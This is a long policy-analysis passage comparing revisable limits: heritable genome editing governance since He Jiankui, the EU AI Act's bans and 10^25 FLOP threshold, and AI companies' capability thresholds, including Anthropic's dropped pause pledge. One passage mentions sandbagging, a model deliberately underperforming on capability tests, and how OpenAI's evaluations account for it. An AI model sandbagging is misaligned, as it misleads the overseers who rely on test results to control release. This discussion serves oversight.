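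The prohibition and the list of conditions forbid the same things today, but they differ once somebody has measured the risks. Under the prohibition, a person can still object for other reasons, such as inequality or the wrongness of designing a child, whereas under the conditions the measurement settles the matter. The burden of proof has also moved to opponents, who now have to explain why permission should not follow.

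In 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in Britain held that heritable editing could be acceptable if it served the welfare of the future person and did not worsen social division. Neither principle restricts editing to disease, and in that respect the council went further than the American academies.

### He Jiankui, and what the second summit left out

The organisers of the second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, had invited He Jiankui, a researcher from Shenzhen, without knowing that he had edited human embryos and that twin girls had been born from them. They learned this when they arrived. He had tried to make the girls resistant to HIV by disabling CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. People can avoid HIV infection by other means.

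In *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, David Baltimore, who chaired the first two summits, and Robin Lovell-Badge, who chaired the third, recall letting He speak to about 400 people in the room and more than a million online. Baltimore then called the experiment irresponsible and said the scientific community had failed to regulate itself. According to The Lancet's *Human genome editing* (2023), a third edited child was reportedly born some months later, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

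The looser language of 2017 is hard to blame for He's experiment, which did not satisfy any list of conditions anyone had written. The twins had no disease to treat, the design was poor, and He had kept the work secret. The organising committee made these criticisms in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018). A flat prohibition might not have stopped him either.

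The same statement contains the largest change in wording in the series. The committee still called clinical use irresponsible, but added that progress since 2015 made it "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials. A translational pathway is the sequence of steps that brings a laboratory technique to patients. The committee listed criteria for the future but did not mention societal consensus. The criteria were strict independent oversight, a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative, a plan for long-term follow-up and attention to societal effects.

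Five of the 14 members had sat on the 2015 committee, but Baylis did not return. A new member, Alta Charo, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, had co-chaired the 2017 report. Charo later wrote that a global consensus was "simply impossible" and asked whether anyone meant to establish it by polling or voting. The committee said only that public acceptability would probably vary between countries, leading to different policies.

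Evans concluded in 2021 that the summit's leaders had implicitly agreed with He Jiankui that heritable editing is acceptable in principle if it is safe and research subjects are protected. Their anger was indeed mostly about how He had worked. But the 2015 statement had already allowed for eventual use, and the words "at present" had faintly suggested it in 1985. The requirement that people other than experts agree disappeared in 2018.

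Two weeks later the presidents of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the two US academies published an editorial in *Science* (Dzau, McNutt and Bai, 2018). *Wake-Up Call From Hong Kong* proposed that academies could help foster "broad scientific consensus on the responsible pursuit" of genome editing. Baylis reads this as a substitute for societal consensus. That is only partly fair, because the editorial ends by asking for an agreement that includes "society as a whole". But she is right about what the agreement would cover. The presidents wanted society to help settle the criteria for editing embryos, whereas the 2015 committee had wanted society to agree that a particular use was appropriate.

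In *Draw clearer red lines around human gene editing* (Cohen, 2018), Victor Dzau, president of the US National Academy of Medicine, said he wanted the technique to move forward. Dzau also wanted a much better definition of "unmet medical need", the criterion that many people thought He Jiankui had violated. Scientists who were editing embryos in the laboratory told Cohen that nobody was yet justified in starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

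### The 2020 pathway

The academies then set up an international commission with the Royal Society. Its report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), sets out the pathway that the second summit had asked for. The commission repeated that nobody should yet use the technique to start a pregnancy. It sorted possible uses into six categories and thought that only two could be considered for the first trials, after much more research.

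The first uses would be for serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples who could not otherwise have a healthy child related to both of them. Such couples are rare because most people who carry a serious mutation produce some embryos without it, so a clinic can test the embryos and transfer a healthy one. Testing fails only when all or nearly all embryos would be affected, as when both parents have the same recessive disease.

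The scientific conditions are demanding. An editing tool can cut DNA in the wrong place, and it can edit some cells of an embryo but miss others, which is called mosaicism. Clinics test an embryo by removing a few cells, so in a mosaic embryo the tested cells may look correctly edited while others still carry the disease mutation. The commission also wanted doctors to monitor the pregnancy and follow the children after birth.

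Robert Ranisch, a German bioethicist, pointed out that the commission required evidence of safety before the first use, although the final evidence can only come from the first children. His comment appears in Angrist, Barrangou and colleagues (2020), *Reactions to the National Academies/Royal Society Report on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a collection of about three dozen responses. Any new drug has this problem to some extent, but a drug trial treats a patient who is already ill and can usually consent. In heritable editing, researchers could avoid the risk entirely by not creating the child. A strict reading of the safety condition could therefore never be satisfied. Under a looser reading, somebody has to make an ethical decision about how much risk to future children is acceptable.

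The commission left the ethical decisions to each country and recommended an international scientific panel to track the evidence. It also suggested an international body that could assess each new class of use beyond the first ones. Arthur Caplan and Carolyn Riley Chapman, bioethicists at New York University, noted that the 2017 report had called for a mechanism to stop heritable editing from spreading beyond serious disease, whereas the commission proposed a procedure for considering that expansion. Of all the changes since 2015, this one fits Evans's account best, because it replaced a barrier with a procedure that could slow expansion but did not rule it out.

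Some readers were already considering wider uses of editing. Bob Williamson, a retired geneticist, thought the commission should have discussed APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. About 100 million people have two copies, and he asked how to weigh the benefit of changing it in their children against safety and charges of eugenics. His question is serious, but a raised risk of disease late in life is very different from the situation of a couple whose every child would be gravely ill.

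### Whether and how

The most basic objection to the pathway is that it addressed the wrong question. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, the historian who had criticised Asilomar, wrote in 2020 that the academies shared the assumptions that had motivated He Jiankui, namely that heritable editing is inevitable and that somebody else will write the rules if we don't. On this view, the commission's plan differed from He's reckless experiment only in being more careful.

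Hurlbut had already made the argument with Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, and Krishanu Saha, a bioengineer. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), published in Issues in Science and Technology, they quoted the geneticist Craig Venter's remark that "the question is when, not if", and replied that deciding how far to go was far from simple. Their *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* (2019) called the academies' commission "premature and problematic" before it had reported. They objected that a single commission would decide which questions were worth asking for countries that regulate biology in very different ways. They wanted scientists to examine their own practices together with scholars from other fields and members of the public from varied political and religious backgrounds.

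Donna Dickenson, Marcy Darnovsky and colleagues also argue that the experts assumed the outcome. Darnovsky and Leah Lowthorp had earlier observed, in *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report* (2017), that two non-governmental academies, funded mostly by the federal government, had strongly shaped the American debate.

Commentators disagreed about how far the commission assumed that heritable editing was coming. Hurlbut infers this assumption from the task the academies set. Samira Kiani, a medical researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, also thought the commission presumed that some nations would go ahead at some point, and she considered this appropriate. Eric Meslin, a bioethicist who generally supported the report, read it differently, noting its heavy qualifications and writing that "no technology is inevitable". The commission said repeatedly that the technique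 was not ready and that countries would decide. But planning for a possible use while leaving the ethics for later has some of the effect of an inevitability claim, even if nobody makes one, because only the planning gets done.

Evans made the same point by comparing the commission to someone who builds an expensive bridge to a remote island with society's money and then tells society that it need not cross. He also noticed that there were barely enough eligible couples in the world for a trial, and concluded that the commission must want other uses later. That inference is weaker, because a commission that wanted to limit the harm of first trials would also start with the few couples who had no alternative.

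Bryan Cwik, a philosopher at Portland State University, defends the work on pathways. Cwik (2021), in *Gene Editing*, argues that questions about how to edit responsibly come before questions about whether to edit, because nobody can judge whether heritable editing is desirable or permissible without a model of responsible use. "Should we edit embryos?" is too vague to answer until someone has specified which embryos, for which diseases, with what evidence and with what care for the children afterwards.

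The 2020 report partly supports Cwik, because its details helped the sceptics. Baylis praised the commission for showing how few parents might benefit. The NIH Director's Blog then asked whether, in such rare cases, the wish for a genetically related child was compelling enough to start society down this path. David Liu, who develops gene-editing tools, still struggled to imagine plausible cases that embryo testing could not handle. If the public had debated heritable editing in the abstract, people would probably have pictured many families waiting for a cure.

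But Cwik's argument works only for people whose answer depends on the details. Someone who thinks it is wrong to choose a descendant's genes can reject the practice without knowing how a good clinic would work. The work also changes the situation it describes, since each solved technical problem makes the next attempt easier. Cwik himself had written in 2020 that no discussion of gene editing is ethically neutral. The commission said it was leaving ethics to others, but it took a position on what justifies editing a child when it restricted the first uses to serious single-gene diseases.

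Asking how to edit heritable genomes can inform the question of whether to do it, as long as somebody goes on to ask that question, which is why the loss of the condition of societal consensus matters. There are good objections to that condition. A contributor to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Editing the Human Genome* (2020) warns of a "naysayer's veto", in which a minority who could not give up their opposition without betraying their values would block everyone else for ever, and suggests that a supermajority might be a more plausible requirement. Baylis replies that consensus need not mean unanimity, and that the effort to reach it matters perhaps more than the result. This answers Charo only in part, because a regulator would still have to know when the effort had succeeded.

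Eric Lander, another member of the 2015 committee, proposed a more workable version with colleagues in 2019, summarised in *Genome editing with the CRISPR‐Cas system*. Countries would voluntarily forbid all clinical use for a fixed period. After that, a country could permit a particular use only if it gave public notice, consulted internationally, justified the use openly and established broad consensus among its own people. This avoids the impossible global vote and still gives the public a decision. George Daley and Lovell-Badge had both sat on the committees of 2015 and 2018. Daley, Lovell-Badge and Steffann (2019) thought it unwise to halt research and deliberation on more responsible uses, but their objection applies more to a ban on research than to Lander's proposal, which concerned clinical use.

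### What has held since 2020

At the third summit, in London in March 2023, the organising committee did not take the pathway further. It wrote that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time", that governance frameworks and ethical principles were not in place, and that public discussion was important for resolving "whether this technology should be used". Lovell-Badge and Baltimore say that such statements should change as science and public concerns do. They knew of no attempts to create edited children after He Jiankui's, but were reluctant to credit the summits for that.

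Their modesty seems right, because laws are the main restraint on heritable editing. In 2016 Congress began attaching a rider to the bills that fund the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medical trials. The rider forbids the agency even to acknowledge an application to make heritable changes, so no trial can legally begin. It has also blocked mitochondrial donation, which Congress had not particularly set out to stop. China changed its criminal law after He's experiment, and since March 2021 a person who implants an edited human embryo can go to prison in serious cases.

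Clinics can avoid one country's law by doing part of the work in another. Doctors in New York altered an embryo by mitochondrial donation, but the transfer and the birth, in April 2016, took place in Mexico to avoid breaking American law. Gaetan Burgio, an Australian geneticist, complained that the 2020 commission wanted to confine heritable editing to countries with expertise and proper regulation, when it is most likely to happen in countries without them.

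Commercial interest has also grown. In 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced that they would work on editing embryos to prevent disease. The essay *Off Target*, published by the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, criticises the release of embryo-editing research before peer review because this can make the technique look "safer and more inevitable than the evidence supports". Investors and patients may form expectations of the technique long before other scientists have checked the data.

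In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. The American society had taken its strong stance ten years earlier. Members of these groups develop treatments for patients' body cells, so they have the same reason as the 1985 working group to want the public to distinguish that work from heritable editing.

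A ten-year halt has an advantage over the conditions of 2015 to 2020 because its end date is fixed. Under those conditions, a company can claim at any time that its technique is now safe enough, and every such claim reopens the argument. The drawback is that the halt ends on that date whatever the evidence shows. The technique may be just as dangerous in 2035, and if nobody has organised the public debate by then, the countries that kept to the halt will have no better basis for a decision. The three organisations also cannot make any country observe the halt.

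The conditions have worked more like delayed permission than like a threshold that could be revised. Each version from 2015 to 2020 described the route to clinical use in more detail, but the summit committees named no result that would close the route, and no body had authority to rule that a condition had been met. The 2023 statement is evidence against this reading because it again raised the question of whether heritable editing should be used at all, which a committee that was merely postponing approval would have had little reason to do. Evans's claim that the somatic barrier has weakened "to the level of ineffectiveness" is true of the expert debate he studied, mainly in Britain and the United States, but not yet of the law.

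Walters and colleagues have proposed who should judge whether the conditions for heritable genome editing have been met in the United States. A technical committee would advise the FDA in public on whether the editing hits its target and produces the expected medical result. A separate bioethics commission, appointed by the president, would listen to affected groups, study public opinion and say what degree of agreement is enough. The health secretary would have to respond to the commission within 180 days and would make the final decision on each trial. Robert Cook-Deegan, one of the three people behind the proposal, admitted in 2020 to "real trepidation" about whether an organised attempt to assess public consensus would succeed.

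In 2019 the government disbanded the NIH committee that used to review gene-transfer proposals in public, and the committee's refusal to consider germline changes ended with it. If Congress left the rider out of one spending bill, the FDA could begin reviewing an application confidentially, and no public body would be responsible for asking whether anyone should make the change.

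## The EU AI Act's bans and the compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, unlike the American rules on heritable editing, specifies who must reconsider its limits and how often. The Act combines fixed and revisable limits. Article 5 bans certain practices, and other articles impose duties on a list of "high-risk" uses. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add uses to that list or remove them. The Act also regulates the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It identifies them mainly by a compute threshold, a number of calculations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is roughly one multiplication or addition.

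### The bans and their exceptions

Article 5 originally listed eight prohibited practices. It bans AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions, exploits weaknesses such as age or disability, or scores people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It also bans using profiling alone to predict that somebody will commit a crime, building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures, and inferring traits such as political opinions from people's faces. The other two bans cover emotion recognition at work and in education, and police use of live facial recognition. All eight have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

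Emotion-recognition software is sold as a way to infer feelings from a face or voice. An employer may not use it to check whether call-centre staff sound bored, but the Act exempts systems meant for medical or safety reasons, such as therapy. A shop that uses the software on its customers does not break the ban, which covers only people at work or in school.

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watch list. The Act bans police from using it in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is searching for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is looking for suspects in crimes on a fixed list, which includes murder, rape, drug trafficking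 and armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the results if approval is refused. A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions, and that law can be stricter than the Act.

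The Act's ban on real-time biometric identification by police in public spaces has built-in exceptions, like American wiretap law, so it is not a red line in the Global Call campaign's strict sense. One worry is that a city that has installed cameras and software to find missing children can cheaply extend their use. Volokh describes this kind of slippery slope, in which a first step lowers the cost of the next. However, only legislators can add a crime to the list of those that qualify for an exception.

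The ban also does not cover facial recognition on recorded footage. Police who use it fall instead under the Act's high-risk duties, which do not apply yet.

### Who can change which limit

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need amending, and to report to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. The next step after the review is different for each list.

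| Part of the Act | What it contains | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Banned practices | Parliament and Council, by passing an amending law |
| Annex III | High-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| Article 51 | The compute threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |

The Commission can change Annex III and the compute threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. It can add a use to Annex III if the use falls within one of the annex's eight areas, such as education or law enforcement, and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. Adding a ninth area requires a new law. The Commission can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk if doing so does not lower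 overall protection.

The Commission cannot tighten or relax the bans in Article 5 by itself. This protects the bans from a Commission that wants to please industry. It also means that a harmful practice nobody foresaw in 2024 may stay legal until Parliament and the Council agree on new legislation.

The yearly review is a real review clause, but it does not specify what evidence would justify a change, and the Commission can conclude each year that no change is needed. The reviews are also due to end when the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts expires. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

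### The first revision

The Act's first revision, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, less than two years after the Act itself. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The start date for systems listed in Annex III moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500, the official reasons were the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

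In November 2025 the Commission had proposed a conditional delay, described in Mondaq's *The EU "Digital Omnibus" Proposal*. The Annex III duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept the latest date. This gave companies certainty, but the duties can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready sooner. Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on a further extension, which is sensible, although the Omnibus itself replaced dates that were fixed.

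The delay may exempt some systems for much longer. A high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin is generally subject to them only if its design later changes significantly, although a separate rule covers systems for public authorities. A company that sells a recruitment tool in 2027 can therefore avoid duties that would have applied under the old timetable. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Omnibus also gave mid-sized companies the lighter treatment previously reserved for small ones and narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so that fewer products count as high-risk.

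The same law added two bans to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics* attributes the ban to a surge in sexualised deepfakes, including some made by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The list therefore seems to have grown more because of a scandal than because of the yearly review.

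The new bans cover only some of the systems that could produce such material, as the Irish law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains. A provider breaks the law if the system's purpose is to produce it. A provider also breaks the law if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get it without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent this. An image generator that could draw a real person naked is legal if its safeguards reliably prevent it from doing so.

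The Act's preamble describes adequate safeguards as those that reflect the state of the art, such as cleaning the training data or filtering the output. A filter that satisfies the law in 2026 may therefore fail it in 2029, because part of the definition changes with the technology while the principle stays fixed. This avoids the slow process of amending Article 5, but companies have to guess what a regulator will consider good enough. The Commission's draft guidelines on the bans were still open for comment when the bans took effect, and would remain so until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

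The first revision kept every original ban and added to the list. It delayed the high-risk duties, which the Commission was always meant to be able to adjust. Bans on social scoring cost European companies little, whereas the high-risk duties affect banks, employers and manufacturers, so the bans have not yet faced comparable pressure.

### Ten to the power of 25

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without interruption, would reach this total in about twelve days.

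A model can legally cross the threshold, but its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because they can be applied before a model exists. A company knows roughly how many chips it will run and for how long, but nobody can test an untrained model's knowledge of pathogens. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was the most common argument for compute thresholds among respondents to a 2024 OECD public consultation. Others said that a compute threshold spares small companies, which cannot afford training runs large enough to reach it.

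Under the Act, a developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model does not carry systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. It must update the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, working paper, August 2026) still gave the threshold as 10^25.

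### Too many models, and the wrong ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, released in July 2025. These estimates put GPT-4 at twice the threshold and Grok 4 at 50 times. Compute grew 25-fold in the 28 months between the two releases, doubling about every six months. Two estimates are too few to establish a trend, but they show how quickly the largest models can go far beyond a fixed threshold.

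The threshold of 10^25 was half of GPT-4's compute, and it would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^26 to be half of Grok 4's. As chips get cheaper, the current threshold covers more developers every year, including some whose models are years behind the best. A respondent to the consultation warned that a number set too low subjects too many models to scrutiny, while one set too high becomes "a decorative measure".

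Whether the Commission should raise the threshold depends on its purpose. If it is meant to single out the few most advanced models, whose abilities nobody understands yet, it has to rise as those models get larger. If it marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous, a rival's larger model is no reason to raise it. Long experience showing that models of about GPT-4's size do little harm would be a better reason.

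Raising the number would not help with capable models that need less compute. In March 2025 a group advising the governor of California named Alibaba's QwQ-32B among the most capable models of the day. The "32B" means 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word in the training text. On that basis, a model of this size reaches 10^25 FLOP only after

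10^25 ÷ (6 × 32 × 10^9) ≈ 5.2 × 10^13 tokens,

or 52 trillion. Meta reported using about 15 trillion for its largest Llama 3 model, so QwQ-32B was probably well below the threshold. The rule of thumb leaves out some later stages of training, but these would have had to be enormous to close the gap.

Better algorithms make the problem worse. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 could be matched two years later with about 2.2 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the threshold. The newer model would be just as able to help a criminal. The Commission's power to designate such a model is useful only if somebody notices the model in time.

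### Staying just under the number

A company near the threshold also has a good reason to stop just below it. If it trains a model with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, it must meet all the duties for systemic risk. At 0.99 × 10^25 it probably has to meet none of them, and using 2% less compute makes the model only slightly less capable.

A developer might also try to keep some compute out of the count, for example by using one model to write training text for another. The Act's preamble closes part of this gap by counting the compute used to generate such text and for later fine-tuning. The problem is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

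Bank regulators have dealt with the gaming of their rules for decades. They require banks to hold capital, money that can absorb losses, in proportion to the riskiness of their loans and investments. Many banks calculated that riskiness themselves and chose favourable assumptions. Under the international Basel III standards, a bank's own figure cannot now fall below 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. If a bank puts its risky assets at 50 billion euros and the formula gives 100 billion, it must use 72.5 billion.

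*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI that companies use internally, before or instead of releasing it. Safety requirements would rise gradually with a model's effective compute-at-risk, which is its training compute multiplied by two factors between 0 and 1. One factor measures how autonomously the model acts and the other measures how many systems and people it reaches, each relative to the highest level in the industry.

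Suppose one model was trained with 10^26 FLOP and has an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2. Its score is 10^25. Another was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, but is the most autonomous and widely connected system in the industry, so both factors are 1. Its score is 9 × 10^24, almost the same as the first model's, even though the first used eleven times the compute. Cutting a training run's compute by 2% would lower the score by 2%, so developers would gain little by stopping at a particular number.

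A model that experts had barely tested, or that behaved inconsistently under attack, would need larger safety buffers, such as more audits or tighter isolation from the internet. The buffers would also grow when capabilities across the industry were rising unusually fast and shrink when progress slowed, just as some bank buffers rise and fall with lending. Mehta argues that rules that visibly relax in calm periods are more likely to survive a change of government.

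Somebody has to decide whether a model's autonomy score is 0.5 or 0.3, and a company will argue for the lower score. Mehta would publish standard tables as a floor, like the one for banks. Because autonomy is measured against the industry's leader, a model's score also falls when a rival releases a more autonomous one, even though the first model is no safer. A buffer defined this way tracks the frontier well but gives no fixed level of danger at which to stop.

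Nobody has tried the system, and Mehta acknowledges limits to the comparison with banking. AI abilities do not appear on a balance sheet that an auditor can check, they can change within weeks, and no central bank can rescue everyone after a failure. Ratios and buffers could therefore give false assurance.

### Changing the measure as well as the number

In September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics to lead a group advising on AI policy. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". The advisers expected any single measure to become outdated, so they recommended that policymakers set up ways to update the values and revise or replace the metrics over time. A threshold might, for example, count a model's users instead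 of the operations used to train it.

The EU Act partly follows this advice. The Commission can change the threshold and add other indicators on its own, but the compute-based presumption is in the Act, so abolishing it would probably take a new law. California's 2025 law also used compute, with a threshold ten times the EU's. GPT-4 would be below California's threshold and Grok 4 five times above it.

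Experts were already divided over compute before California's report or law appeared. In autumn 2024, researchers from the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements about thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The 166 who took part came from universities, governments, companies and civil society, and 116 of them finished. Almost a third of those who gave a location lived in the United States.

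| Statement, paraphrased | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Nobody should use compute alone to judge whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
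| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents were most divided on whether some thresholds should use training compute. They were more willing (0.68) to use compute to select models for further scrutiny, as the EU does. Respondents from companies, however, disagreed slightly with this use on average (−0.17), while the rest mostly agreed (0.79). Companies have an interest in avoiding scrutiny, but they know best how loosely compute and ability are related.

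Schuett and colleagues used "future-proof" to mean that thresholds should change often, but admit that some respondents may have taken it to mean thresholds that last. The high rating could therefore combine support for opposite policies. Respondents also wanted thresholds to be the same across countries (1.14), which is harder to achieve if each country updates them often. The researchers also concede that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and so may have implied that they were. A few respondents thought the survey was based on the assumption that risk rises directly with capability.

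### Other countries' limits

Few countries have followed the EU in setting numerical limits for general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI or something similar, only the EU and South Korea use a technical trigger or let an authority designate particular models. The others rely on a written description, which is harder to evade by shortening a training run but leaves more room for argument about what it covers.

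The researchers counted 127 prohibitions as of 30 July 2026. Ninety ban a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities, and the rest are in guidance, strategies or bills that have not passed. No prohibition specifies a capability level at which it takes effect. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. However, the study excluded defence and national security rules, which may contain others.

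The EU's law has the same division. Article 5 bans surveillance and manipulation, which have identifiable victims, while the revisable compute threshold and its duties cover the danger that a model might help somebody build a weapon. Legislators already had privacy and criminal law to build on when they wrote the bans. To ban help with weapons, they would have had to decide how much help is too much and how to test for it before a model is released.

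A ban in binding law may still go unenforced. Schwab and colleagues found that 56% of the prohibitions do not mention any way of detecting a breach. The share is highest among absolute bans, at 27 of 39, mostly because they are in criminal codes and ethics charters that rely on complaints or ordinary policing. Prohibitions that provide for detection usually leave the regulated company to monitor itself. The count covers only what the texts provide for, so an active regulator could do better than its rules suggest.

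The EU's new ban on intimate imagery will test how far enforcement can rely on complaints. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and people can complain to them or go to court. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps off their services. Someone who finds a fake nude of herself online has a reason to complain, but if a company trains a model to just under 10^25 FLOP, nobody harmed by it would know to report it.

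## AI companies' own thresholds and how they were changed

The EU's compute threshold is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The leading AI companies base their limits directly on a model's abilities, and they write, test and revise those limits themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause at such a limit. In September OpenAI announced that a model had crossed the company's highest threshold, and two days later it began releasing the model with restrictions.

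### How a company sets a threshold

A capability threshold describes a danger. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model has "High" biological capability if it can give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI tests for that ability and commits to a response before it knows the result. If a model reaches High, the company must tighten security and must not release the model without safeguards against misuse.

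OpenAI runs automated tests on every frontier model it plans to release. A score above a preset level indicates that the model may have crossed a threshold, and slower checks, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, help confirm the result. The testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined criminal could, so they use a version that almost never refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats the score as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. If a model deliberately did worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging, OpenAI would assume a higher score than it measured.

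Applying these thresholds takes more judgement than applying the 14-day limit on embryo research. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, reviews the results and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leaders can accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

At a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable unless mitigated. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep the risk below those thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields.

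Each company decides what risk is intolerable, so it can keep its promise by raising the threshold. Governments seem to have recognized this problem, because 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). Two years later, Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and found no prohibition that specified a capability level.

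Companies set quite different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. One of OpenAI's definitions of its Critical level is a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI tripled the rate of progress, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of this OpenAI one.

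### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards matched to what a model can do. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

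Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now promises to pause only if it has a significant lead over its competitors, so if a rival is close behind, it may continue without safeguards it once required. The new text separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. It also adds a public roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and a procedure for outside reviewers to examine them.

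Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also said its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

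Critics thought Anthropic had given up the most important part of its policy. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, an anonymous article, calls the pledge the policy's "one clause with teeth" and objects that the replacement depends on the judgement of Anthropic's own leaders. It also describes the old pledge as unconditional, which overstates it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had also warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar commitments.

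The same post concedes that it had been "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic was binding itself to the mast, as Ulysses did. The concession is important because people who believe a company is bound give it credit for restraint it has not promised. But if Anthropic would not have kept the pledge when it mattered, saying so in advance was more honest than waiting to be found out.

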